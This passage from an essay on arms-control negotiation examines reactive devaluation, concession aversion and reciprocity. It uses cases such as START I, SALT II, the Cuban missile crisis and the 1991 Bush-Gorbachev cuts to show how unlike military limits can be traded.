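| Gorbachev | 44% |

Most of the gap came from distrust of Gorbachev rather than confidence in Reagan, because the deal drew nearly as much support when it was attributed to the analysts as when it was attributed to the president. Some of this distrust was reasonable, since someone who knows little about missiles may wonder why a rival likes a particular deal. The survey also covered passers-by, who had no staff to study the terms for them.

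Later experiments found the same tendency elsewhere, with exceptions. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002) reports three studies. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed Palestinians had written it. In the second, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. When a proposal was attributed to Israel's dovish government, Arabs and Jewish hawks thought it was bad for their own side, but Jewish doves did not. Devaluation therefore depends on what people think of the author, not just the author's nationality.

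Governments make such decisions in groups. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, found that groups were about as prone to reactive devaluation as individuals.

An offer can also seem less valuable just because it has become available. Ross and his colleagues asked Stanford students to compare two plans for reducing the university's investments in companies that did business in South Africa. The students tended to rate whichever plan the university seemed about to adopt as the smaller concession. Similarly, a government that gets a limit it has demanded for years may decide that the limit was never worth much.

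### Why giving something up feels worse

In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) suggested *loss aversion* as one cause. People usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In a negotiation this becomes *concession aversion*, where each side weighs what it gives up more heavily than what it receives.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used missiles to explain the problem in *Conflict Resolution* (1995). If each country feels losses twice as strongly as gains, each will want its rival to scrap two missiles for every one it scraps itself. They thought negotiators might overcome this when both sides were giving up the same thing, since they could agree to trade one for one. There is no such obvious rate when the two sides give up different things.

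In the example, A gives up 4 and gets 6. If A counts its loss double, the deal is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and A refuses. B gives up 3 and gets 7, so even if it also counts its loss double, the deal is worth 7 − 6 = 1 and B would still accept. With losses doubled, even the more equal terms discussed earlier, in which each state gives up 4 and gets 7, would look like a loss of 1 to both.

Milder versions of the two biases can have the same effect when combined. Suppose A values B's limit 20 per cent less because B offered it, and weighs its own loss 20 per cent more heavily. A then counts a gain of 6 as 4.8 and a loss of 4 as 4.8, so it has no reason to sign.

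Nobody knows whether governments weigh military losses twice as heavily as gains. That ratio comes mostly from people choosing between small gambles, and loss aversion is weaker for things people hold in order to trade. Nixon, for instance, did not seem to feel he was losing much when he gave up Safeguard. Concession aversion is probably strongest for systems that officers already use and rely on.

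### When a rival does not recognise a return

The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of give and take in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986). With *specific reciprocity*, two partners exchange things of equal value in a fixed order, as in a prisoner swap. With *diffuse reciprocity*, the members of a group follow shared standards and expect favours to even out over time, without keeping an exact account. For example, friends might take turns paying for dinner.

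When rivals trade unlike limits, each side's promise depends on the other's, as in a prisoner swap, but the two promises are only roughly equal, as with favors between friends. Unlike friends, rivals don't trust each other enough to let any difference be made up later. If they don't say clearly which concession answers which, each may remember its own and overlook the other's. In late 1979, Moscow promised to withdraw some of the tanks, and Washington some of the warheads, that they had argued over in Vienna, but neither treated the other's step as a concession made in return for its own.

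In *The Psychology of Reciprocity in International Relations* (1988), the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson argued that states return a concession only if they recognise it as one. Whether they do depends on how much they think the rival gave up and why. They feel little obligation if they believe the rival was acting out of weakness, had planned the step anyway or was setting a trap. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, said he would rather have these men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

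The side that makes the concession often fails to see the problem. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argue that leaders with peaceful intentions assume those intentions are obvious to everyone, so they do too little to reassure the other side.

Experiments suggest that even a large concession may not be enough to reassure a rival. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, tested reactions to another country's troop movements. People saw the mobilisation of a small part of its army as hostile, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used the Iran nuclear deal to study who changes their mind after a gesture that requires sacrifice. Those who did were mostly the people who needed the least reassurance, so the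 gesture left Americans more divided.

In 2021 political scientists asked 4,575 Americans to imagine that Russia had closed some of its military bases in the Arctic. When the United States started with nine bases and Russia with seven, and Russia closed one, 37 per cent wanted the United States to close some of its own. Only 18 per cent did when the United States started with seven and Russia with nine, and Russia again closed one. If Russia closed seven of its nine bases, support rose to 44 per cent, so most people still didn't want the United States to close any. They seem to have cared less about what Russia gave up than about which country would have more bases afterwards. An exchange of unlike limits would do badly by this standard, because each side would keep its lead in something.

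### Ways to make a trade look fairer

Negotiators can set the same overall limits for both sides while giving each different obligations. Under START I, both countries accepted limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. But a limit of 154 heavy missiles applied only to the Soviet Union, which promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 launchers a year for seven years, according to PNND, an international network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament. Similarly, A and B could both accept ceilings of 20 satellites and 5,000 drones, though A would have to scrap only satellites and B only drones to meet them.

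The drawback of equal ceilings is that they allow new building. B could double its satellites and A could add 4,000 drones. A treaty written this way also hides the bargain. If A later withdrew from the satellite limit, B might find nothing in the text to show that it had accepted its own drone limit in exchange. The treaty should therefore say that neither limit remains in force without the other, even though this would make the trade easier for critics to find.

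SALT II protected its equal headline totals in a different way. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), negotiators based the main treaty, which was to last until 1985, on the Vladivostok totals and put limits on cruise and mobile missiles in a protocol lasting about three years. This postponed some of the hardest comparisons, but it also meant the limits on these missiles would expire first.

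A proposal from a third party may avoid some of the suspicion, as the analysts' version did in the 1986 survey. Washington and Beijing would struggle to find an outsider that both trust, but American and Chinese experts who already meet could publish a joint plan. These experts would not know the secret capabilities that determine what each limit is worth, so officials would have to rewrite much of the plan. A government can also more easily abandon terms that it has presented as someone else's idea.

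Each state could instead act separately and invite the other to follow. In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood recommended that a government announce a series of small unilateral steps in advance and carry them out whether or not the rival responded at once. Larson found support for this approach in the negotiations over Austria, which American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied since 1945. Moscow had to make several concessions before Washington believed it was serious, and the four powers agreed in 1955 to leave. A strict policy of matching the rival's last move might have failed, because neither side would have made the first concession.

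Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev moved much faster in 1991. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and surface ships. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts. Neither had to win a vote or agree on how many artillery shells equalled a naval missile. But they did not provide for inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all its promises. For AI, parallel steps like these would suit limits that a state can monitor from outside and reverse quickly, such as keeping drones away from a border, but they would be a poor way to give up something permanently.

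Finally, each government could defend the bargain at home in its own way. In October 1962 President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as Khrushchev withdrew Soviet ones from Cuba. Americans heard only that Khrushchev had backed down. The secrecy made the deal easier for Kennedy to accept, but Khrushchev could not show his colleagues or the public what he had won. When Moscow tried to put the promise in writing, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, returned the letter, so Khrushchev would have had no document to prove a breach if Washington had kept its missiles in Turkey.

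Secrecy would be harder to keep in a long agreement that needed money from Congress. The two governments could publish the same terms and stress different benefits, but each would hear what the other told its public. If American officials boasted that they had crippled China's drone programme by giving up satellites they no longer needed, Chinese officials would have trouble calling the trade fair.

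A leader's reputation also affects how an offer is received. Voters usually trust a hawk who makes peace more than a dove, because they assume a hawk would not give much away. In the Arctic experiment, though, Americans trusted a foreign hawk less. When the United States had more bases and Russia closed one, 30 per cent wanted to respond in kind to a hawkish Russian leader, compared with about 46 per cent for a dovish one. A hawkish leader may therefore find it easier to defend an unlike exchange at home but harder to convince the rival that the offer is genuine.
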